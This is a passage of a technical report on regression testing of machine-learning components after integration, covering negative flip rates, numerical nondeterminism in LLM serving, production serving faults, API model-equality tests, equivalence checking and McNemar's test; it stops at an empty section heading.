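# Regression testing of machine-learning components after integration: sampling, perturbation and formal robustness checks

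## Regression testing, learned components and integration

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to software, to check whether what worked before still works. A regression is a defect or difference in behaviour that the change introduced. According to *REST API Testing in DevOps* (2024), a study of a healthcare application under continual development, regressions often come from integration, when a change to one module causes another that relies on it to behave incorrectly.

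A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include an image classifier that names the road sign in a camera picture and a large language model (LLM) that answers staff questions about a clinical database. Engineers test the component, accept it and build it into a product. When they later compress the classifier to fit a small chip, replace the camera or retrain the classifier on more pictures, they need to know whether the old test results still apply.

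In this report, the baseline version is the component as engineers last tested and accepted it, and the candidate version is the component after integration or an update. Both versions run on the same fixed set of test cases, called the regression suite. An oracle determines whether each output is correct. It may be a person's label for an image, a written rule, a unit test, or a judge who reads the answer.

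### What ordinary regression testing takes for granted

Das and Gary (2025), in *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments*, restate a definition that Rothermel and Harrold gave in 1997. There is a program P with a specification S, and a modified program P′ with a specification S′. A test case consists of an identifier, an input, and the output that the specification prescribes for that input. Regression testing concerns only what the two specifications have in common, and therefore only the tests that both versions share, T ∩ T′. New features get new tests, which are a separate matter. The most thorough procedure, retest-all, runs every shared test on both versions:

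RetestAll(P, P′) = 1 if P(t) = P′(t) for every t in T ∩ T′, and 0 otherwise.

Das and Gary leave the release decision to the team, which may look at the differences and release even if the result is 0.

Rerunning every test ("retest-all") takes time, so teams often run only a selection. The classical method is to use the source code to find which functions an edit can affect, then run the tests that execute those functions. Such a selection is "safe" if it includes every test that would expose a fault.

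Regression testing of ordinary software relies on two properties that learned components lack. The first is a specification that covers the inputs. Somebody has written down what an ordinary program should do, so a tester can work out the correct output for a new input. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning as replacing detailed specifications with representative data sets. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), by a working group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, draws the same contrast, with behaviour determined essentially by instructions in classical software and by data in a learned component. The labels in a data set give the right answers only for the inputs somebody collected. For other inputs there is no written rule to consult, and machine learning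 was usually chosen because nobody could write one.

Changes to a learned component also don't stay in one place. A programmer who corrects a date format edits a few lines and can list the functions that call the edited code. Retraining can adjust weights throughout a network, and each weight contributes to the answers for many inputs, so an update meant to help with snow-covered signs may alter the answer for a clean sign in sunshine. The answers that change are not always borderline cases. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, now long superseded, to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. They ran each input 20 times to see how steady the answers were. In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong between models, the model gave the same answer all 20 times.

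Source-code analysis cannot find such changes, because no line of source has changed. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, conclude that safe selection is not guaranteed by construction for retrained modules, and that one has to measure how many regressions a selection rule misses. They tested a simulated two-armed robot that put a peg into a hole by running separately trained modules in sequence, starting with one for reaching. Swapping the reaching module for another trained version, with the other modules and the starting positions held fixed, raised the success rate of the whole task by as much as 55 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 59. These swings were large partly because the versions were so uneven. One module in the set succeeded in 88% of trials on its own, and no other exceeded 32%.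 A normal update would probably change the success rate less.

### Integration and the changes that call for a re-test

Integration means putting the tested component where it will run and connecting it to the surrounding system. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe it as happening in stages, with the model going onto computing hardware, the hardware into a subsystem, and the subsystem into the final platform. Engineers connect the component's inputs to sensors and its outputs to the rest of the system. In the road-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use as an example, preprocessing software between the camera and the model evens out light levels, removes noise and resizes the image. After the model, a database tracks objects from frame to frame, and a decision component controls the brakes.

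An LLM feature also combines a model with other software components. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides the feature into three layers: guardrails that filter inputs and outputs, an orchestration layer that fetches documents and builds the prompt, and the application that shows the user the answer. Testing the model alone exercises none of these layers.

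The changes that call for a re-test fall into three kinds, according to what has moved.

When engineers deploy a model without retraining it, they keep what it learned but change how it runs. Paterson and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that develops its detector with the software library TensorFlow but must convert it to the lighter TensorFlow Lite for the vehicle's hardware. The conversion stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision, which may change some of its outputs.

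Regression testing is most obviously needed when somebody retrains, fine-tunes or replaces the model. That may be someone outside the team that uses it. Ma and colleagues report that by November 2023 OpenAI had twice updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo, and that developers who called it could not see the updates. A developer in that position has the candidate version in production before learning that it exists.

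Finally, the surrounding system can change while the model stays the same. For example, a manufacturer may fit a new camera, a programmer may alter the resizing step, or the decision component may start braking after two detections instead of three. A stored test suite can easily miss such changes. If its images were saved after preprocessing, they bypass the camera and the resizing step, so the suite will return the old results however badly the new camera performs.

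In this scheme, a prompt can count as part of the component or as part of its surroundings. Ma and colleagues treat an LLM and its prompt together as the equivalent of one trained classifier, so editing the prompt produces a new version. In Zhou's layers, the prompt template is part of the surroundings. Either choice works as long as the record of each test run names both the model and the prompt, because the two interact. When Ma and colleagues moved from the March 2023 to the June 2023 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on one data set fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples.

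Zhou's framework turns this into a rule for when to test. A team keeps a frozen regression suite, a compact set of high-value cases that covers core workflows and failures seen earlier, and runs it automatically whenever one of the following changes:

- the LLM provider or the model version
- the prompt templates or the algorithms that rank retrieved documents
- the underlying document collection, if the update is a major one

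The provider and version trigger covers new model versions, and the other two cover the surrounding system. The list omits deployment without retraining, which is understandable for a product that rents its model, because the customer seldom learns that the provider has moved to other hardware or a more compressed copy. The triggers miss silent version updates for the same reason. Zhou's framework also calls for re-running selected tests periodically on the live system, which could catch such changes. For a rented model, these periodic runs seem to merit as much attention as the triggers. Zhou based the framework on existing literature and experience with one assistant in a clinical research platform, and nobody has yet measured how many regressions its triggers would catch.

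### Three claims that go by one name

When a team reports that "the tested behaviour still holds", it may be claiming any of three things.

*Same outputs* means that the candidate returns what the baseline returned for every case in the suite. The retest-all formula computes this by comparing the outputs, so no oracle is needed.

A negative flip is a case that the baseline got right and the candidate gets wrong. The *no negative flips* criterion is met when there are no such cases. Checking it requires the oracle and both versions.

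*Requirement met* means that the candidate satisfies a stated requirement, such as naming at least 95% of the signs correctly, regardless of the baseline's results.

In ordinary software, the three claims usually hold or fail together. The baseline typically passes every test, and each test often has only one right output. Any changed output is then wrong, so it is a negative flip and violates the requirement to pass every test. A learned component starts with some accepted failures, so one claim can hold while another fails.

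For example, a road-sign classifier might have a regression suite of 2,000 labelled images (the numbers are invented, and later sections reuse the example). The baseline classifies 1,900 images correctly, and the updated candidate classifies 1,920 correctly. The candidate corrects 60 of the baseline's errors but misclassifies 40 images that the baseline got right.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
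|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 1,860 | 40 | 1,900 |
| Baseline wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |

If the requirement is 95% accuracy on the suite, the candidate meets it with 96%. The other two claims are false. There are 40 negative flips, which is 2% of the suite. At least 100 outputs have changed, and perhaps as many as 140, because the two versions may have given different wrong signs for the 40 images they both got wrong.

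If the update had brought the 60 gains without the 40 losses, there would be no negative flips, but the outputs would still differ on at least 60 images. This improved candidate would be right on 1,960 images, or 98%. If the manufacturer raised the requirement to 97%, the candidate would pass, but the baseline would fail with 95%, even though its outputs had not changed and it had no negative flips.

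A component can fail a requirement even when its outputs are identical and no new threshold has been set. If the baseline is moved to a slower processor, all 2,000 labels may match, but on the road each label may arrive after the car has passed the sign. A suite that only compares labels would miss this. Hawkins and colleagues give worst-case execution time as an example of something to check once the component is in the vehicle.

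If the oracle stays the same, identical outputs rule out negative flips. This no longer holds when the correct answer changes. For example, a software company might move a menu while its assistant keeps giving the old directions word for word. Rothermel and Harrold's definition excludes such a case from regression testing because the two versions no longer share its specification. Someone still has to notice the case and remove it from the suite or relabel it.

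Identical output is a nearly useless criterion for an LLM that writes free text. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) starts from the idea that an application should return the same answer before and after a change of model, but recognises that an LLM may not return exactly the same answer twice even when the model stays the same. Ma and colleagues note that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next word. Zhou therefore compares each new configuration with the baseline by checking constraints, such as whether the answer now contains a factual error or whether a refusal has weakened, rather than looking for identical text. Comparing outputs directly is useful, however, for a small classifier on a new chip. It is easy to do and needs no labels, so engineers can use as many pictures as they like.

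A real update can meet its accuracy requirement and still introduce negative flips. In one comparison by Ma and colleagues, updating from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on 1,000 online comments from 86.1% to 93.8%, but the newer model misclassified 1.8% of the comments that the older one had classified correctly, or about 15. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed these new errors. It might also have set the wrong requirement, because 959 of the 1,000 comments were non-toxic. A program that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than both models, without detecting any toxic comments.

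Many teams check only averages. Google's course for engineers, *Production ML systems*, recommends comparing a new version's quality with the previous version's, to catch a sudden drop, and with a fixed threshold, to catch a slow one. If a team accepts losses of up to half a percentage point per release, a classifier that starts at 96% can fall to 94% in four releases without failing any comparison with the previous version, and only the fixed threshold will stop it. But the road-sign candidate passes both checks, because they measure average quality and miss its 40 negative flips.

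In the study by Ma and colleagues, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong over the updates, too many for a team to treat each one as a bug. They propose testing slices, which are subsets of cases that share a meaningful property, such as comments about politics, and raising an alarm when the result for a slice falls by more than a set amount. *CASPER* (2026) builds on this proposal with an automated method. A slice result is still an average, so it can hide some changes from right to wrong, but it hides fewer than the overall average does, and the team can see where to look.

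### Stage 6 of AMLAS

Safety engineers have mostly settled on checking whether a learned component meets its requirements. AMLAS, first published by a group at the University of York in February 2021, is guidance for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Its six stages run from deciding which safety requirements the learned component must meet, through data, training and verification, to deployment. By the end of Stage 5, the engineers have evidence about the model. In Stage 6, they must show that the requirements are still met once the model is part of the system.

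The argument in the 2021 version has two branches, integration and operation. For integration, the engineers run the component inside the system through a set of operational scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light, and assess the results against the safety requirements. They have to justify their choice of scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests on the actual target system or with hardware in the loop, where real equipment runs in a simulated environment. For operation, the engineers argue that the requirements will still be met in service. They list the errors they expect in the model's inputs and outputs, and design the system to tolerate them. For example, pedestrians do not vanish, so the system can ignore a gap of a few frames in which the model fails to detect one. The engineers also monitor the assumptions behind the earlier tests. If they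 tested the pedestrian detector only for daylight, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

Hawkins and colleagues apply the whole process to the first deployment and to "any subsequent deployment required to update the component". Each update therefore requires revisiting the argument, and evidence from the previous deployment does not apply by default.

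In their 2025 account, Paterson and colleagues describe the steps in more detail. The engineers record their assumptions about the deployment hardware, sensors and software libraries, check the real platform against that record, test the integrated component, and then assemble the argument. In the road-sign example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one stands on the planned path within 80 metres, report a nonexistent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Converting the model to TensorFlow Lite may make it somewhat worse, so the team re-runs its verification on the deployment hardware to show that the model still meets all three requirements. The example is illustrative, and Paterson and colleagues give no measured results for it.

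So a candidate can pass Stage 6 with changed outputs, including negative flips, as long as the totals stay within the requirement. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the requirement captures the danger. The 95% figure counts frames, regardless of how the missed ones are distributed. A baseline can meet it with missed frames scattered over many signs, and a candidate can meet it with all its missed frames on the approach to one junction, but only the candidate causes the vehicle to drive through that junction without stopping.

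AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning that ends before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say they are concerned with conventional networks such as image classifiers rather than LLMs. Zhou cites AMLAS as a model for structured safety arguments but has to add separate tests for refusals, leaked data and invented facts, which have no counterpart in a classifier's requirements.

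## Changes in behaviour without retraining

A trained model consists of its weights and a description of the calculation that turns an input into an output. Running it also requires code that prepares the input, software that does the arithmetic on a particular chip and, for an LLM, a server that handles requests from many people at once. Changing any of these can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

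### Conversion, precision and preprocessing

LLMs also move between software libraries, as the road-sign detector did when its team converted it to TensorFlow Lite. Hugging Face Transformers supplies reference versions of many open LLMs, and vLLM supplies faster versions of the same models for use on servers. Developers have to write the calculation separately for each library, and the two versions may give different results. Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, collected 13 bugs that the developers of these libraries had confirmed and fixed. In one, one library used the exact form of an activation function and the other used an approximation. In another, vLLM used the wrong scheme to encode word positions for GPT-J, an older open model. Bugs like these usually cause no crash or error message, and the model still produces text.

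The detector's conversion also lowered the precision of its weights. If a chip stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, representing values from −1 to 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart. A weight of 0.123 is then rounded to 16/127, or about 0.126. Each error is small, but a network has many weights, and together the errors can turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

Preprocessing faults can be much larger and just as hard to notice. Some image libraries return the colours of each pixel in the order red, green, blue, and others return them as blue, green, red. If a programmer swaps one library for another and overlooks this, a red stop sign reaches the classifier as a blue one. The array still has the right shape, so the program runs without an error.

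### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and round the result of each addition to fit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a decimal example with three significant digits, in which 1230 plus 23.4 is 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

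A different total can change the decision. For example, a road-sign classifier might add up contributions to a score for each sign, rounding to three significant digits after each addition, and pick the sign with the highest score. Suppose "give way" scores 10.1, and the contributions to "stop" are 10.0 and four of 0.04. If the classifier starts with 10.0, rounding removes each 0.04, so "stop" scores 10.0 and the classifier picks "give way". If it adds the four small contributions first, they come to 0.16, so "stop" scores 10.2 and the classifier picks "stop".

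- With the largest number first, 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. The same happens with the other three small numbers. "Stop" scores 10.0, and the classifier answers "give way".
- With the small numbers first, they add up to 0.16, and 10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. The classifier answers "stop".

The exact total is 10.16, so "stop" is the answer that the weights call for.

Some number formats in actual use are not much finer than this. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one. BF16, a 16-bit format in which many LLMs run, keeps only 7, or between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16 the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

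An LLM at temperature zero makes this kind of choice for every token (a word or part of a word). Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model on the same question that produced identical text up to a point. At the next token, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs chose different words and then continued from different texts.

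One experiment tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The least stable model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of its answers differed at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on that set varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. On the AIME 2024 competition problems the standard deviation was 9 points, which is equivalent to fewer than three of the set's 30 problems. The "same outputs" requirement from the previous section failed almost everywhere, while a requirement on average accuracy might well have been met.

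Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting each one to FP32 just before use. This used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

### Batching with other people's requests

Sources disagree about why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads on the chip, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for LLMs. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, all the results were identical to the last bit, even though the chip was working in parallel.

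They attribute this to batching, in which a server processes requests that arrive together as one batch. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can do a complete sum for one request. When it is small, some cores would stand idle, so the program splits a single sum across several cores and adds up the parts afterwards, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. This explanation fits the measurements by Yuan and colleagues well enough, since they changed batch sizes and hardware between runs.

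Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard server completed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the deterministic one took 42 seconds after some tuning.

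A team may run its regression suite on a quiet test server, where batches are small, while users get their answers from a busy one. It therefore makes sense to run the suite at several batch sizes, including those typical of production. A deterministic server makes the comparison cleaner, because any remaining difference must come from the change under test. Determinism does not make results portable, though. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists the GPU model, the driver version and library updates as further causes of numerical differences.

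### Comparing with stored reference outputs

The usual check on a conversion or a new server compares the deployed program with the one that engineers tested.

1. Run the baseline program on a fixed set of inputs and save its scores for every class or token, not just the final answer. Keep the inputs in their rawest form, such as camera frames before resizing. Record the versions of the model, the libraries and the hardware.
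2. Run the candidate program on the same inputs, on the hardware where it will work.
3. Compare the scores within a tolerance. A common rule accepts a candidate value c for a reference value r if |c − r| ≤ a + b × |r|, where a is an absolute tolerance and b a relative one. Compare the final decisions as well.
4. If the comparison fails, save the output of every layer in both programs and look for the first layer at which they part. Then give the candidate's version of that layer the reference's input. If its output is now right, the error came from further up.

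TTrace, a tool for checking distributed training described by Zhan and colleagues, automates the last step by matching intermediate results with those of a trusted program. This works best when the two programs have the same layers, because an optimised library may merge several operations into one and leave some intermediate results without a counterpart.

Engineers should base the tolerance on measurement. They can run the baseline at several batch sizes and again in FP32 to measure how far correct programs differ, then add deliberate faults, such as swapped colours or the wrong activation function, to measure how far broken ones differ. A usable tolerance lies between the two ranges. If the ranges overlap, no tolerance on the final scores can separate correct programs from broken ones, and the engineers need higher precision, other inputs or a comparison of layers. They should not loosen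 the tolerance whenever a test fails, a habit that Thinking Machines Lab criticises.

A tolerance on the largest difference in scores is safer than one on the average, which can hide large changes on a few images. Suppose the road-sign classifier's scores move by 0.001 on 1,990 of the 2,000 images in its suite and by 0.5 on the other ten. The average difference is 0.0035, so a team that accepts an average of 0.01 will pass the candidate, though ten signs may now have the wrong name. Even a small difference can change a decision if two scores are close. If no score moves by more than ε, the top answer is certain to stay the same only when it leads the second by more than 2ε, because the first may fall while the second rises. With ε = 0.01, a "stop" score of 4.300 and a "give way" score of 4.285 could change places while both stay within tolerance. Images with a lead of 2ε or less are therefore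 worth checking one by one.

Comparing text generated by an LLM would exaggerate the differences, since one switched token changes everything after it. A tester can instead feed both programs the same fixed text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token at each position. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly measures nondeterminism by changes in token probabilities rather than in the finished text, which allows a finer analysis.

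### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Servers can introduce errors other than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that serves its Claude models. Anthropic runs these models on three families of chips and sells access directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Models |
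|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix on 4 September, fully rolled out by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| The most probable token went missing | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

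The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for a coming version with a context window of one million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers. At first the fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too.

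The second fault was a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that did not belong in the answer. Users who wrote in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, ran some operations in FP32 to save time. Two operations that should have picked the same most probable token could therefore pick different ones. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the sampling code to fix the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate routine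 for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and configurations, this routine returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic has since switched to an exact routine, which is slightly slower.

Before a release, Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks were not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer to a benchmark question could still be right. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could look at. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Users began complaining in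 early August, and the company opened its investigation late in the month. On 12 September it announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place.

A test suite can easily miss a fault of the first kind. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is a 45% chance that a suite of 100 independent requests will include none of them. If it does include one, the average score will usually move by no more than a point. A suite that Anthropic ran on a correctly configured server, bypassing the routing, would not have detected the fault.

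Comparing token probabilities with a stored reference would probably have exposed the second fault, since a Thai word with a high probability in an English sentence stands out even if the model does not pick it. To expose the third, the comparison would have had to use the right batch size and include the sampling step. Anthropic said it had built evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and would run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems.

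### Tests for users who see only the answers

A customer who uses a model through an API normally gets back little besides text. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that a change in that text may come from new weights, new safety rules, a new serving system or ordinary randomness, and that the customer can't tell which. In their small trial, a database function that Anthropic's Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test on one day and failed one the next. They take this as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change, but with only three to five runs per prompt, chance would explain it just as well.

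To separate chance from change, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test. The user collects one set of answers from a reference, either a trusted copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date, and a second set from the API today. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The test measures how similar the answers within each set are and how similar answers from different sets are:

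distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If the reference gives "red light ahead" and "red light here", and the API gives "red sign ahead" and "red sign here", the two answers within each set share two words. The four possible pairs between the sets share 2, 1, 1 and 2 words, an average of 1.5. The distance is the sum of the two within-set figures minus twice the between-set average, or 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. It would be about zero for two sets from the same distribution. The user estimates how large a distance chance alone could produce by repeatedly drawing both sets from the reference, or shuffling the answers between the two sets, and recalculating the distance.

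Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. They had five open models continue passages from Wikipedia, using 25 prompts with ten answers each. They then compressed the models or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the median power was 77.4%. It was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also had more than a 50% chance of detecting fine-tuning after just 42 steps, even on computer code unrelated to the Wikipedia passages.

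They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's published weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost at most a dollar. The other 20 endpoints may still differ from Meta's weights, because the audit used a stricter threshold and compared characters instead of tokens, both of which make differences harder to detect. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

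A distance does not show whether the answers got worse. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). A customer who gets a positive result has reason to rerun the regression suite.

These tests are also poor at detecting faults that affect only some requests. If a share w of the answers comes from a faulty server, the distance is w² times what it would be if all of them did. In Anthropic's worst hour the share was 16%, which reduces the distance to about a fortieth of its full value. A share of 0.8% reduces it to less than a ten-thousandth, which is too small to detect with a sample of ordinary size.

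Later work makes more use of the reference model. The Rank-based Uniformity Test of 2025, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises, takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. It ranks the API's answer among the local ones by the probabilities the local copy assigns. If the API runs the same model as the local copy, every rank is equally likely. The user needs those probabilities, so the method suits open models. *DiFR* contrasts such tests of distributions with checks in which the provider and the checker share the random seed used for sampling. With a shared seed, the checker can examine individual answers instead of relying on their frequencies.

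### Showing that two programs compute the same function

All these checks depend on the inputs somebody chose, but for a very small component, a solver can cover every input. In *EquivFusion*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a dot product in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with a circuit of logic gates meant to compute the same thing. Each of the two vectors held two 8-bit numbers, so there were about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Their tool feeds both versions the same unknown input and has a solver search for values that make the outputs differ. With 8-bit outputs the solver found none, which proves that the two versions are equivalent. With 32-bit outputs it found a mismatch, which Zhu and colleagues traced to the way the circuit extended the signs of intermediate numbers. The 8-bit version was unaffected because it kept only the lowest eight bits of the result, which sign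 extension does not change.

An LLM is far too large for this, so Zhan and colleagues break the problem into pieces with a tool called EMERGE. It records the computation graphs of the two programs (every operation and where its inputs come from) and runs both programs on the same inputs. It then works forward from the weights.

Transformers and vLLM both implement GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, but one library stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. EMERGE detects this by comparing the values. When both programs apply the same operation to matching inputs, the results must match too. When the values agree to within 0.01 but the operations differ, EMERGE constructs a general rule that would explain the agreement. For example, one library's "multiply and add" operation equals the other's if the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. EMERGE then checks the rule, using a solver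 to prove it where the mathematics is explicit and otherwise testing it on random inputs. If the rule holds, EMERGE treats the two results as equal. The two programs count as equivalent once their final outputs match. If they never do, EMERGE reports the earliest step it could not match.

It established equivalence for a correct pair of programs in each of five model families, taking between 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 and just under six minutes for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. It detected 10 of the 13 known bugs, while TTrace detected 7. It also found 8 new problems, all of which the developers confirmed. For GPT-2, both libraries ignored a setting that scales the attention scores, but only when the user chose certain faster routines. vLLM's version of the first Qwen model lacked a scaling step for long inputs. Short test prompts would not have revealed this, because the step matters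 only beyond the model's basic context length.

The result as a whole is only partly proved. Of the 86 rule applications that the five models needed, the solver proved 64. The other 22, mostly about attention and other merged operations, were checked only with random tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no case in which a tested rule led to a false result, but they accept that this could happen. The method also assumes that the recorded graph is complete and that the chosen inputs exercise every branch. Two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that the inputs never reached, and the third arose while loading the weights, which happens outside the graph. Routing between servers is also outside the graph.

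The solver's arithmetic proofs treat numbers as exact, so "equivalent" here means equal before rounding. Two programs that pass may still add numbers in different orders, round differently, and output different words when the top scores are nearly tied. Proofs about robustness have a similar gap.

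## Previously correct cases that a new version gets wrong

Proofs of equivalence stop being useful once a team retrains or replaces a model, because the new version is supposed to give some different answers. The team then wants to count the negative flips, which are the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips are the reverse.

### Three ways to count negative flips

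Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, proposed reporting negative flips as a fraction of all test cases. Two variants divide by something else:

- Negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all cases in the suite
- Conditional negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ cases that the baseline got right
- Negative flip impact = negative flip rate ÷ the candidate's error rate

In the road-sign example, where accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, the rate is 40/2,000, or 2.0%, and the conditional rate is 40/1,900, or 2.1%. The candidate makes 80 errors, an error rate of 4%, so the impact is 2.0/4.0, or 50%, which means half of the candidate's errors are new.

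The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, here 3.0% − 2.0% = 1 percentage point. Gains of 60 and losses of 40 therefore produce the same change as gains of 20 and no losses. The impact needs careful interpretation because it can rise when a candidate gets better. If the candidate had made only 50 errors, including the same 40 negative flips, the impact would be 80%.

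Papers measure these regressions differently, sometimes under the same name. Yan and colleagues calculate the negative flip rate by dividing the number of newly wrong cases by all cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the same term but divide only by the cases that the baseline got right. When they replaced Google's Gemma 1.1 with Gemma 2 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Gemma 2 got 217 of the 880 questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly wrong. Their rate is 24.7%, but dividing by all 3,000 questions gives 7.2%. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, report "flips", which also include wrong answers that became correct. Published rates are therefore safest to compare using the raw counts.

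### McNemar's test

The road-sign candidate gained 60 images and lost 40. Testers commonly use McNemar's test, published in 1947, to check whether a net gain of 20 could be luck. Its null hypothesis is that both versions are equally accurate on the population of images that the suite samples. If so, a changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the 100 changed images should split roughly 50 to 50.

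statistic = (losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (40 − 60)² / 100 = 4.0

Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the probability of a value of 4.0 or more is about 0.046. The exact version of the test gives the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin split 60 to 40 or more unevenly, which is about 0.057. These results fall on either side of the usual 5% limit, so a release decision shouldn't depend on which version the team happened to choose. The exact version is the better choice when only a few results have changed.

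McNemar's test ignores the 1,900 images that both versions got right or both got wrong. With 400 losses and 400 gains, the statistic would be zero, although a fifth of the suite had gone from right to wrong. With no losses and 20 gains, it would be 20, and the exact p-value would be about 0.000002. The test therefore detects only a net change in accuracy, so a high p-value does not rule out regression, and a low one may accompany many negative flips. To estimate how often negative flips will happen in use, the team needs a confidence bound on the negative flip rate.

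### First measurements on images and text

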